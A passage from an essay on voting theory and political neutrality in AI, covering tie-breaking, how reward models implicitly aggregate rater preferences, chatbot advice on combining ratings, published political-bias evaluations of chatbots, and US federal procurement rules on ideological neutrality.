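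Moulin's condition requires the ban on unanimously rejected options, although *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (2026) states it without the ban. According to *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020), without the ban a symmetric rule exists unless the number of options is a sum of divisors of the number of voters, each greater than 1. No such divisors of 100 add up to 3, so a symmetric rule exists for the square, but in the tie above it would have to pick the concert, which all 100 residents rank last. With a fourth option, no symmetric rule exists even without the ban, because 4 is 2 plus 2 and 2 divides 100. The simplest impossible case, in the *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), has two voters and two options. Each voter prefers a different option, and the rule has no other information for choosing between them.

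Exact ties are fairly rare in large groups. If each resident were equally likely to prefer the market or rest, 100 residents would split evenly about 8% of the time, and 10,000 residents about 0.8% of the time. The proof is therefore better evidence that perfect symmetry is unattainable than that tie-breaking does much harm. The scale a city uses and how it treats missing forms will probably matter far more often.

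A designer can break the tie with a fixed ordering of the options, which gives up option symmetry, or by giving one resident a casting vote, which gives up anonymity. She could also pick a winner at random or leave the tie unbroken.

### Tossing a coin, or doing nothing

A coin toss between market and rest satisfies both kinds of symmetry if the conditions apply to chances. It gives every resident an expected rating of 5, the same as her average if the two uses alternated. But if the city tosses once and keeps the result permanently, either the traders get an outcome they rate 2 or the keepers get one they rate 0.

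Tossing every week gives much more equal results. Over 50 Sundays, each side can expect 25 and usually gets between 18 and 32. So the council also has to decide how often to toss, and that decision matters more to the losers than whether the coin is fair.

Different lotteries also give different chances. If the city draws one resident's name and follows her first choice, the market has a 45% chance, rest 35% and the concert 20%. Halpern and colleagues describe the maximal lottery, which sets the chances so that no other lottery would beat it by majority preference on average. When majority preferences form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, it spreads the chances among several options. In the Sunday vote, the concert beats both rivals head to head, so the maximal lottery gives it a 100% chance. Both lotteries are anonymous and have option symmetry, but a trader would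 much prefer the random draw because it gives the market a 45% chance instead of none.

An aggregator that abstains still affects what happens in the square on Sunday, though abstaining may look more modest. If the square has always held a market and the system reports no decision, the market continues. A high threshold has the same effect. Suppose the city will change the use of the square only if 60 residents prefer the change, and 55 residents prefer both the concert and rest to the market. The market stays. The threshold treats all voters alike, but it breaks option symmetry by giving the existing use an advantage.

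Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) say in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that taking no position "implicitly favors the stronger side". This is often true, but for the square it is safer to say that taking no position favours whoever benefits from the present arrangement. If the square were already closed on Sundays, taking no position would favour the 35 keepers over the 45 traders.

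Changing the subject can also favor one side of a dispute. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools, and the system answers that the current share is 30%. Some people will take that as support for 30%.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has a voting rule built into it too. Its reward model usually fits the raters' choices between pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry formula. If two answers have scores *u*(*a*) and *u*(*b*), the model predicts that a rater will prefer the first with probability

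e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*)).

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied reward models trained on comparisons from raters who differ in ways not recorded in the model's inputs. They proved that in an idealised setting, with unlimited comparisons between all pairs and no restriction on the score each answer can have, the learned scores rank answers by their Borda count. They define an answer's Borda count as the average probability that it is preferred to other answers.

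The proof relies on the fact that training adjusts each answer's score until the answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score raises the predicted win rate against every rival, so the answer with the higher average win rate must have the higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results, though its application to raters who disagree is much more recent.

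Suppose a developer trained a reward model on the residents' choices between pairs of uses for the square. The concert beats the market in 55% of comparisons and beats rest in 65%, an average of 60%. The market and rest each average 45%, so the model gives them the same score. Only the differences between scores matter, so we can set that score to 0, which puts the concert at about 0.41. The model therefore predicts that residents are evenly divided between the market and rest, although 55% of them prefer rest.

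The reward model also fails to capture how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from rich families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 of 100 users each lose 1 point of usefulness when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20 each gain 10. Mentioning it produces a net gain of 120 points but loses 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out, even if the developer has no wish to disadvantage poorer students.

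Giving strong feelings less weight isn't always a fault. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. They suggest that the reward model learn a range of possible scores for each answer, so that a developer can see where raters disagree. In one experiment, a version that judged each answer by the low end of its range gave harmful answers the higher score on 13% of prompts designed to elicit them, compared with 25% for a standard reward model trained on the same data. Judging by the low end resembles picking the use of the square with the highest minimum rating, so it is another voting rule that favors some raters over others.

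According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), every objective for learning preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) observes that nobody writes this rule down. It is implicit in how the reward model fits the labels in training from human feedback, and in the wording of the principles in Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles.

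Small decisions about the data can change which aggregation rule a reward model follows. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce the raters' votes on each pair to a single majority label before fitting the model. The model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. The concert wins two contests, rest wins one and the market wins none, so the market and rest no longer tie.

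Near-duplicate answers can also break the tie. If the developer lists a morning concert and an evening concert, with residents evenly divided between them, the market averages 45% and rest about 42%. If she lists two kinds of market instead, each averages about 47% and rest moves ahead with 48%. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers in crowded regions, but someone must decide when two answers count as close.

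The language model's habits before this training also matter. In the idealised case, the probability of an answer after training is proportional to its probability before training times e^(β × score), where β sets how strongly the developer pushes the model towards high scores. Suppose that before this training the model recommends going to the market 60% of the time, resting 30% and going to the concert 10%.

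| Strength of training | Market | Concert | Closed for rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Mild (β = 1) | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Strong (β = 10) | 9% | 87% | 4% |

The reward model gives market and rest the same score, so at either strength the trained model still recommends the market twice as often as rest, and the residents' answers have no effect on this ratio.

### Asking a chatbot to decide

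A group can also give its ratings to a chatbot and ask what to do. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested how the language models GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus respond. Each task gave a model two people's ratings of five options. In 1,200 of the 2,000 tasks, the option with the highest total rating differed from the one with the highest minimum rating. Half of these tasks used random ratings and half used real ratings of films.

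When the prompt didn't say how to combine the ratings, the models still chose an option in 93% to 98% of cases. On the random ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the option with the highest total 95.5% of the time, Qwen 3.6 Plus 59.2% and Claude Sonnet 5 43.9%. On the film ratings, the shares were 55.6%, 60.9% and 26.9%. Nearly all the other choices went to the option with the highest minimum. The models could apply either rule, since they made no mistakes in 1,500 trials when told which one to use.

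Two people with the same ratings could get different advice because they used different apps. They could even get different advice from the same app, because repeating an identical prompt changed the choice in 8% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 20% for Claude Sonnet 5. Nobody has told users that the advice varies by chance, or decided how often it should.

Du describes these as patterns of behaviour rather than fixed policies, because they varied with the ratings and the wording. The tests also involved only two people and a single exchange, so they do not show what a model would do with a whole town.

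The models behaved very differently when the user told them not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences. They almost always set out what each approach would choose and asked which one to use. This is a more helpful kind of abstention, since it shows people the choice they have to make. But in one of Du's examples, the user is one of the two people affected. She rates the option with the highest total at 1 and the option with the highest minimum at 4, while the other person rates them at 9 and 4. If the model asks her which approach to use, she can get the option she prefers by choosing the highest minimum and presenting that choice as a matter of principle.

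### What follows from unequal effects

The case that defaults have unequal effects can be set out in steps:

1. An aggregator that always gives a result must have some rule for combining preferences, along with settings for scales, missing answers and ties.
2. For some sets of preferences, two such defaults pick different winners, although both treat voters and options symmetrically.
3. Where people disagree about the options, a different winner leaves some of them better off and others worse off.
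4. Neither the preferences nor the symmetry conditions single out one default as correct.
5. So in these cases, whichever default the designer adopts helps some people and hinders others, compared with a default she could equally well have adopted.

The second step fails when people agree. If every resident put the concert first, all the rules for the square would choose it. The rules can also give the same result without unanimity. With 60 traders, 25 keepers and 15 musicians who rate the options as before, the market wins on first choices, in the runoff, by the Borda count and by the sum of ratings, whether or not the designer rescales them. The keepers would still be unhappy, but the default wouldn't be the cause.

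However, trained systems don't always follow unanimous preferences. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple, restricted kind of reward model can give the lower score to an answer that every rater prefers. The model has to fit all the comparisons with the same few parameters, so it may get that pair wrong in order to fit others better.

The fourth step fails if people have already agreed on a baseline. Suppose the residents adopted the plain sum of ratings years ago for all town decisions and still accept it. The other rules are then only alternatives the council could have used, and a trader who loses under the agreed rule has little reason to measure his loss against the result of first-choice voting. Without such an agreement, the comparison has the same baseline problem as neutrality of effect.

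Residents who already know the ratings will find it hard to agree on a voting rule. Suppose they vote on whether to use first-choice voting, a runoff or the Borda count, and each resident ranks the rules by the results they would give. Traders prefer first-choice voting because it gives them the market, keepers prefer the runoff, and musicians prefer the Borda count. Their rankings of the rules match their rankings of the options for the square, so whichever rule they use to count the votes will win. The residents have a better chance of agreeing if they choose a rule before anyone fills in a form.

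Someone could also object that exact equality is too strict a test. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) describes a similar debate about fairness in prediction, where several measures of fairness cannot all be satisfied perfectly at once. It cites a study of 18 real-world datasets in which researchers found many models that came close to satisfying every measure once they allowed a small disparity. Defaults can also have nearly equal effects when a decision can be divided or repeated, as with the weekly coin toss. This is much harder to achieve when the city must choose one use permanently.

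Even where the argument succeeds, it does not show that a default is unfair. Any permanent use of the square leaves some group worse off than another use would. If unequal effects were enough to make a decision unfair, every available decision would be unfair, and calling one unfair would not help anyone choose. A default may also have neutral aims and reasons. For example, a designer may fill in missing answers with the midpoint because she thinks it is the most cautious guess, without trying to help the traders or judging the value of rest.

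A complaint of unfairness needs something more. The keepers would have good reason to complain if the city had opened its online form only on Sundays, when they do not use computers, and then dropped everyone who failed to reply. They would also have good reason if the software broke every tie in favour of the first option listed and the market was always listed first. Losing one tie that way would be bad luck, but the keepers would lose every tie, and the city could easily prevent this by shuffling the list.

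Unequal effects are therefore a good reason to look more closely at a default. The city can run the same ratings through each setting it considers reasonable and publish the winners. If every setting produces the same winner, there is little basis for complaining about the default. If the winners differ, as they do for the square, the council cannot defend the result by saying that it merely counted the ratings, and should explain why it chose the setting it used.

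## What current neutrality tests for AI systems measure

People who test a commercial chatbot usually have only its answers, so they cannot run the underlying ratings through different settings. By the time the chatbot answers, the developer has already combined the training text, the raters' judgements and the written rules, and a filter may have removed something from any of the three.

Suppose one developer deletes the Sunday keepers' ratings from her training data because she thinks their customs are backward, while another never recruited any keepers. Both developers' chatbots recommend the market in nine conversations out of ten. A test that measures only the chatbots' answers gives them the same score, although only the first developer used a filter, and her reason for using it violates neutrality of justification. A city can still use such a test to detect a possible problem, but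 what counts as a problem depends on the conception of neutrality behind the test.

### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues argue that political neutrality in AI is impossible. They begin with Rawls's neutrality of aim, then argue that every answer takes some position, that a moderate view is a political position like any other, and that the ideal of neutrality itself favours values such as tolerance. They add that developers depend on biased data and raters, and that a model whose answers balance out on average can still give a biased answer.

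These are reasons to doubt that answers can be neutral in content or effect, but they leave open whether a developer can refrain from trying to help one side. Fisher and colleagues' only argument about intentions is that nobody can fully discern them, which makes neutrality of aim hard to verify.

They also quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". This counts against Iwasa's report that Raz thought neutrality could not even be approximated. But Raz may have accepted degrees of neutrality in principle while doubting that a state could make much use of them.

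Fisher and colleagues propose eight approximations. The table applies each to a resident who asks a chatbot how the city should use the square.

| Approximation | What it requires | The resident gets |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No response | Nothing |
| Avoidance | Related information instead of an answer | The square's size and opening hours |
| Reasonable pluralism | Every reasonable view | A case for each of the three uses |
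| Output transparency | A label on a partial answer | "Hold the market", marked as leaning towards trade |
| Uniform neutrality | Similar answers whoever asks | The same answer as her neighbours |
| Reflective neutrality | A system that shares the user's bias | Whatever suits her own outlook |
| System transparency | A description of the whole system's bias | A notice in the app about its leanings |
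| Neutrality through diversity | Enough variety among all available systems | A different answer from each chatbot |

The first four techniques apply to a single answer, the next three to a whole system, and the last to the range of systems in use. Fisher and colleagues rate the techniques on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, and none does well on all five. Uniform neutrality falls short only on user agency. But a chatbot that tells every resident to choose the market is uniform. Like anonymity in a voting rule, uniformity prevents a system from treating people differently based on who they are, but it doesn't protect views that the system discounts for everyone.

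Reasonable pluralism is more demanding because the answer has to include the case for rest. But someone must decide which views are reasonable, and that decision is a kind of filter. Transparency doesn't make the answer any less partial. A keeper might still find a transparent answer more useful than a polite refusal, since she would learn which way the system leans, though not why.

### Paired requests and charged questions

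A chatbot can also be partial by refusing only one side's requests, which is hard to notice from a single refusal. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair address the same topic, such as healthcare policy, from opposing political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's own models, grades the two answers. If one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points, the pair scores badly for even-handedness. The grader also records refusals and whether the answers acknowledge opposing views.

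Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%). Eleven days after publication, Anthropic corrected a different figure, the share of Sonnet 4.5's answers that acknowledged opposing views, from 28% to 35%.

The smaller gaps between models mean little because Anthropic ran its own models with a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation) that told them to be even-handed, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. The choice of grader seems to matter less. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But graders can agree and both be wrong. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two models sometimes disagreed because GPT-5 passed a pair in which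 one answer seemed helpful and neutral but failed to engage with the request.

The paired test mainly measures neutrality of treatment, because it compares what each side receives and doesn't measure whether anyone changes her mind. A chatbot trained without the keepers' ratings could do well on most of it. It might write equally good essays in favour of the market and in favour of rest when asked for both, and still recommend the market whenever a council asked it to choose.

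OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that varies how a user asks. It covers 100 topics with five questions each, from a charged liberal version through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. On immigration, for instance, one question calls border policy racist and another calls immigration an invasion. GPT-5 thinking, an OpenAI model, grades the answers for five faults:

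- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing a political question without good reason

The final score runs from 0 to 1, and a lower score means less bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones.

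Most of these faults are failures of treatment too. The penalty for personal opinions comes closer to neutrality of justification, because it discourages a model from stating a political judgement in its own name. But it covers only stated judgements, so a model whose training gave such a judgement extra weight could act on it without stating it or being penalised. The grading instructions also follow OpenAI's Model Spec, so a test built on them would be unlikely to detect a rule in that document that favours one side.

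OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. That total includes answers unrelated to politics, such as recipes and spreadsheet formulas, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in a thousand concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers would be one political answer in ten. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions.

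### Equal approval

Both companies used AI models for grading. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) used human raters instead in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They recruited 7,434 Americans and chose 20 disputed policy issues, such as abortion and gun control. For each issue, they took ten questions from Reddit, ranging from neutral to strongly charged, and generated eight answers to each question, 1,600 in all. Each participant stated a position on four issues, read one answer on each without knowing which model wrote it, and rated it on seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response". The study collected 208,152 ratings.

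Their definition has two parts. Let *s*₁(*y*) and *s*₂(*y*) be the average approval that each side of an issue gives an answer *y*, on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement).

1. Discard any answer if another one would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's.
2. Of the answers that remain, choose the one with the smallest gap |*s*₁(*y*) − *s*₂(*y*)|.

Stray and colleagues call the result maximum equal approval. The first step prevents a model from achieving balance by displeasing everyone equally. These are the average scores over all 20 issues:

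| Answer | More conservative side | More liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Both sides liked Grok's default answers less than the two-paragraph answers, though approval was just as even between the sides. The two-paragraph answers best met the definition on 60% of issues, and people's approval of them was, on average, less than 10% lower than their approval of answers that argued their own side. A score of 0.68 lies between "neither agree nor disagree" at 0.5 and "agree" at 0.75, so it indicates real but fairly mild approval, not that 68% of people approved.

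Approval is an effect of an answer, but not the kind that neutrality of effect concerns. Two sides could approve of an answer equally while it persuaded many people on one side and nobody on the other. Stray and colleagues accept this, arguing that an AI that never persuaded anyone would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind.

Equal approval also differs from equal treatment. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when they got the two-paragraph answer instead of one that argued their side. Stray and colleagues deny that the answer was biased, since each side had its paragraph, and attribute the fall to people's dislike of seeing the other side included at all. Their explanation is reasonable, but they judge the answer by what each side received rather than by how much each side approved of it.

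The difference would matter if a developer trained a model to equalise approval. Suppose traders are content with a paragraph for each side, while keepers dislike any answer that makes a case for Sunday trading. The developer could then equalise approval only by shortening the traders' paragraph or annoying the traders in some other way. The side that was harder to please would get more of the answer, much as the opera lover would get more money under a rule that equalised success.

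Approval ratings can still reveal unequal treatment that a word count would miss. If an answer gives each side 80 words but makes a weak case for rest, the keepers will probably notice. Participants also explained their ratings in writing, so a tester could separate people who thought the answer misrepresented their side from people who objected to hearing the other side. Only the first complaint is good evidence of unequal treatment.

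The definition also gives each member of a smaller side more weight. Because it compares the averages of two sides, a member of a 10% minority moves her side's average nine times as much as a member of the 90% majority moves his. Stray and colleagues see this as an advantage, since minorities often have less power. Some critics think formal equality preserves the existing distribution of power. Stray and colleagues also reply that people often dispute which side has more power, and that favouring one side could drive the other to a different source of information.

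Someone must also decide which positions count as sides. The study used two per issue, but Stray and colleagues suggest choosing *k* positions in a way that guarantees representation to any cohesive group making up at least 1/*k* of the population. With three positions, the square's traders and keepers would qualify but the 20 musicians would not. With five, the musicians would qualify too. The threshold is a preference filter based on group size, so it passes the test of justification, but a small sect would have reason to doubt that it had been treated equally.

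### What American agencies may buy

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), signed on 23 July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second principle, developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them.

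The word "intentionally" makes this mostly a test of aim. A classifier that marks down the keepers' prose would pass as long as nobody intended the result, so the rule shares the weakness of other tests of aim: a designer can pass by not checking for such effects. But it differs from neutrality of aim in two ways. First, it concerns the judgements that developers encode, not their aims. A developer who discounted the keepers only because he feared a crowd would fail the test of aim, but could argue that he had encoded no ideological judgement of his own. Second, the exception permits a non-neutral aim if the developer discloses it. Vendors may comply by publishing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations, which is close to what Fisher and colleagues call system transparency.

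The order's own neutrality is open to question. The only ideology it names as an example of dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). It gives accuracy as its reason and cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, which people of any outlook could recognise as a fault. But its list of DEI concepts also includes unconscious bias and systemic racism, which many people regard as factual claims for researchers to test. An agency that treated every mention of them as dogma would be using a neutrality requirement to settle a dispute.

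*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) is a memorandum telling agencies how to apply the order. It repeats the rule about intentional encoding but omits the words about DEI. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable-use policy, summary documents about the model, user guides and a way to report biased outputs. They may also ask for system prompts, the kinds of output that safety filters block, and the results of bias tests, including paired-prompt tests. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, objects that this lets vendors evaluate themselves.

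The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, then drafted a contract clause. The March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), kept the ban on intentional encoding but dropped the exception for judgements that users prompt or can find out about. It also let the government test systems against its own undisclosed benchmarks. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the June draft was stricter. It replaced the March draft's standard of commercial efforts with a requirement that contractors "ensure" compliance, and it listed ways in which ideological content could enter a model, including fine-tuning and the selection of training data. This list brought the June draft closer than any other version of the rules to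 covering preference filters.

GSA abandoned most of this in the final clause, issued on 28 September 2026 and effective from 19 October. The clause replaces the earlier principles with a single duty to use reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, 2026). It also drops the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements (FedScoop, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government may still test a system for "unsolicited ideological content".

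The order still contains something like a test of aim, and Vought's guidance runs until December 2027 unless his office decides otherwise. But GSA's contracts no longer repeat that test. Compliance depends instead on how carefully the contractor worked and what the system produces. Officials therefore don't have to prove intentions, but whoever decides what counts as ideological content has more power. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that some commenters on the drafts were relieved by the final clause but still worried about how it would work in practice.

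### Whether alignment has to lean left

The liberal lean that Stray and colleagues found in most default answers fits a good deal of earlier research. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, thinks critics are wrong to treat such a lean as a defect. Alignment is the training that is supposed to make a model helpful, harmless and honest, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

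1. Developers should train models to be harmless and honest.
2. Harmlessness, as developers understand it, means avoiding injury, prejudice and exclusion, which are concerns that the left stresses more than the right.
3. Honesty means following the best evidence, and the right more often rejects expert opinion on matters such as climate change.
4. So a model trained successfully to be harmless and honest will lean left.
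5. So anyone who wants to remove the lean is arguing against alignment.

Hagendorff supports the middle steps with studies of personality and government policy, and with an experiment in which training models to be more truthful increased their left-leaning bias. He concedes that many studies of political bias in language models use poor methods, but finds their agreement convincing.

The step about harm is the weakest. People who disagree about abortion disagree about who is harmed, so an instruction to avoid harm favours one side only after somebody has decided what counts as harm. Hagendorff comes close to this point when he notes that developers' guidelines omit loyalty, authority and sanctity, values that conservatives tend to stress. The lean therefore results from what developers chose to include, and they could have chosen differently.

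The approval figures are also evidence against calling the lean "inevitable". GPT's default answers had the largest liberal lean, with a gap of 0.12, but the gap shrank to 0.01 when Stray and colleagues asked the same model for a paragraph from each side. Several models' default answers also pleased conservatives more on school vouchers and on legal protection for hate speech. Hagendorff could answer that presenting both sides sacrifices honesty where one side has the facts wrong. That is a fair point about vaccines, but the study asked about policies, and people who accept the same facts can want different policies.

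Even if alignment did produce a lean, this wouldn't show that developers had a partial aim or a partial reason. Suppose 100 false claims about policy are in circulation, 60 popular on the right and 40 on the left. A chatbot that corrects all of them will contradict the right more often, though it applies one standard to everyone. Another chatbot corrects all the claims popular on the right but only half of those popular on the left. Both lean left if we count corrections, but only the second treats the sides unequally. We still wouldn't know its developer's aim, because the training data may have contained few corrections of left-wing errors.

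Suppose a chatbot refuses to help a keeper write a sermon against Sunday trading but readily helps a trader write an advertisement for his stall. The developer may have set a filter to block threatening texts, and it may have mistaken talk of divine punishment for a threat, or she may think that piety has no place in modern life. The refusals are identical, but only the first reason is neutral. Hagendorff's defence of the lean would not always supply a neutral reason. He says that attempts to reduce it legitimise "morally regressive positions". That is a reason of justice when the position is that some race deserves fewer rights, but when the position is reverence for tradition, it is a judgement about the worth of a way of life.

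### A discount that leaves no trace

None of these evaluations compares a model with a version trained without the filter. A developer could make that comparison by training two reward models on the same ratings, one with every rater at full weight and one with the discount, then asking the resulting chatbots the same questions. The difference in their answers would show what the filter changed. Outsiders can't do this because they have neither the ratings nor the weights.

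The comparison would show the size of a discount but not the reason for it, which the filtered totals for the square didn't show either. Designers who chose the same weight for different reasons would train the same model, and each test of its answers would give the same score whatever the designers' reasons.

Only documents or testimony could show the reason, and the federal rules call for few documents that would. Vought's list covers system prompts and blocked outputs but not raters or the weight each one received, although agencies may ask for more. GSA's final clause requires a system that works in intermediate steps to provide a summary of the steps it records. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* notes that this summary does not explain the model's internal reasoning. It also would not reveal the discount, because the designer applied it during training, before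 anyone asked the system a question.
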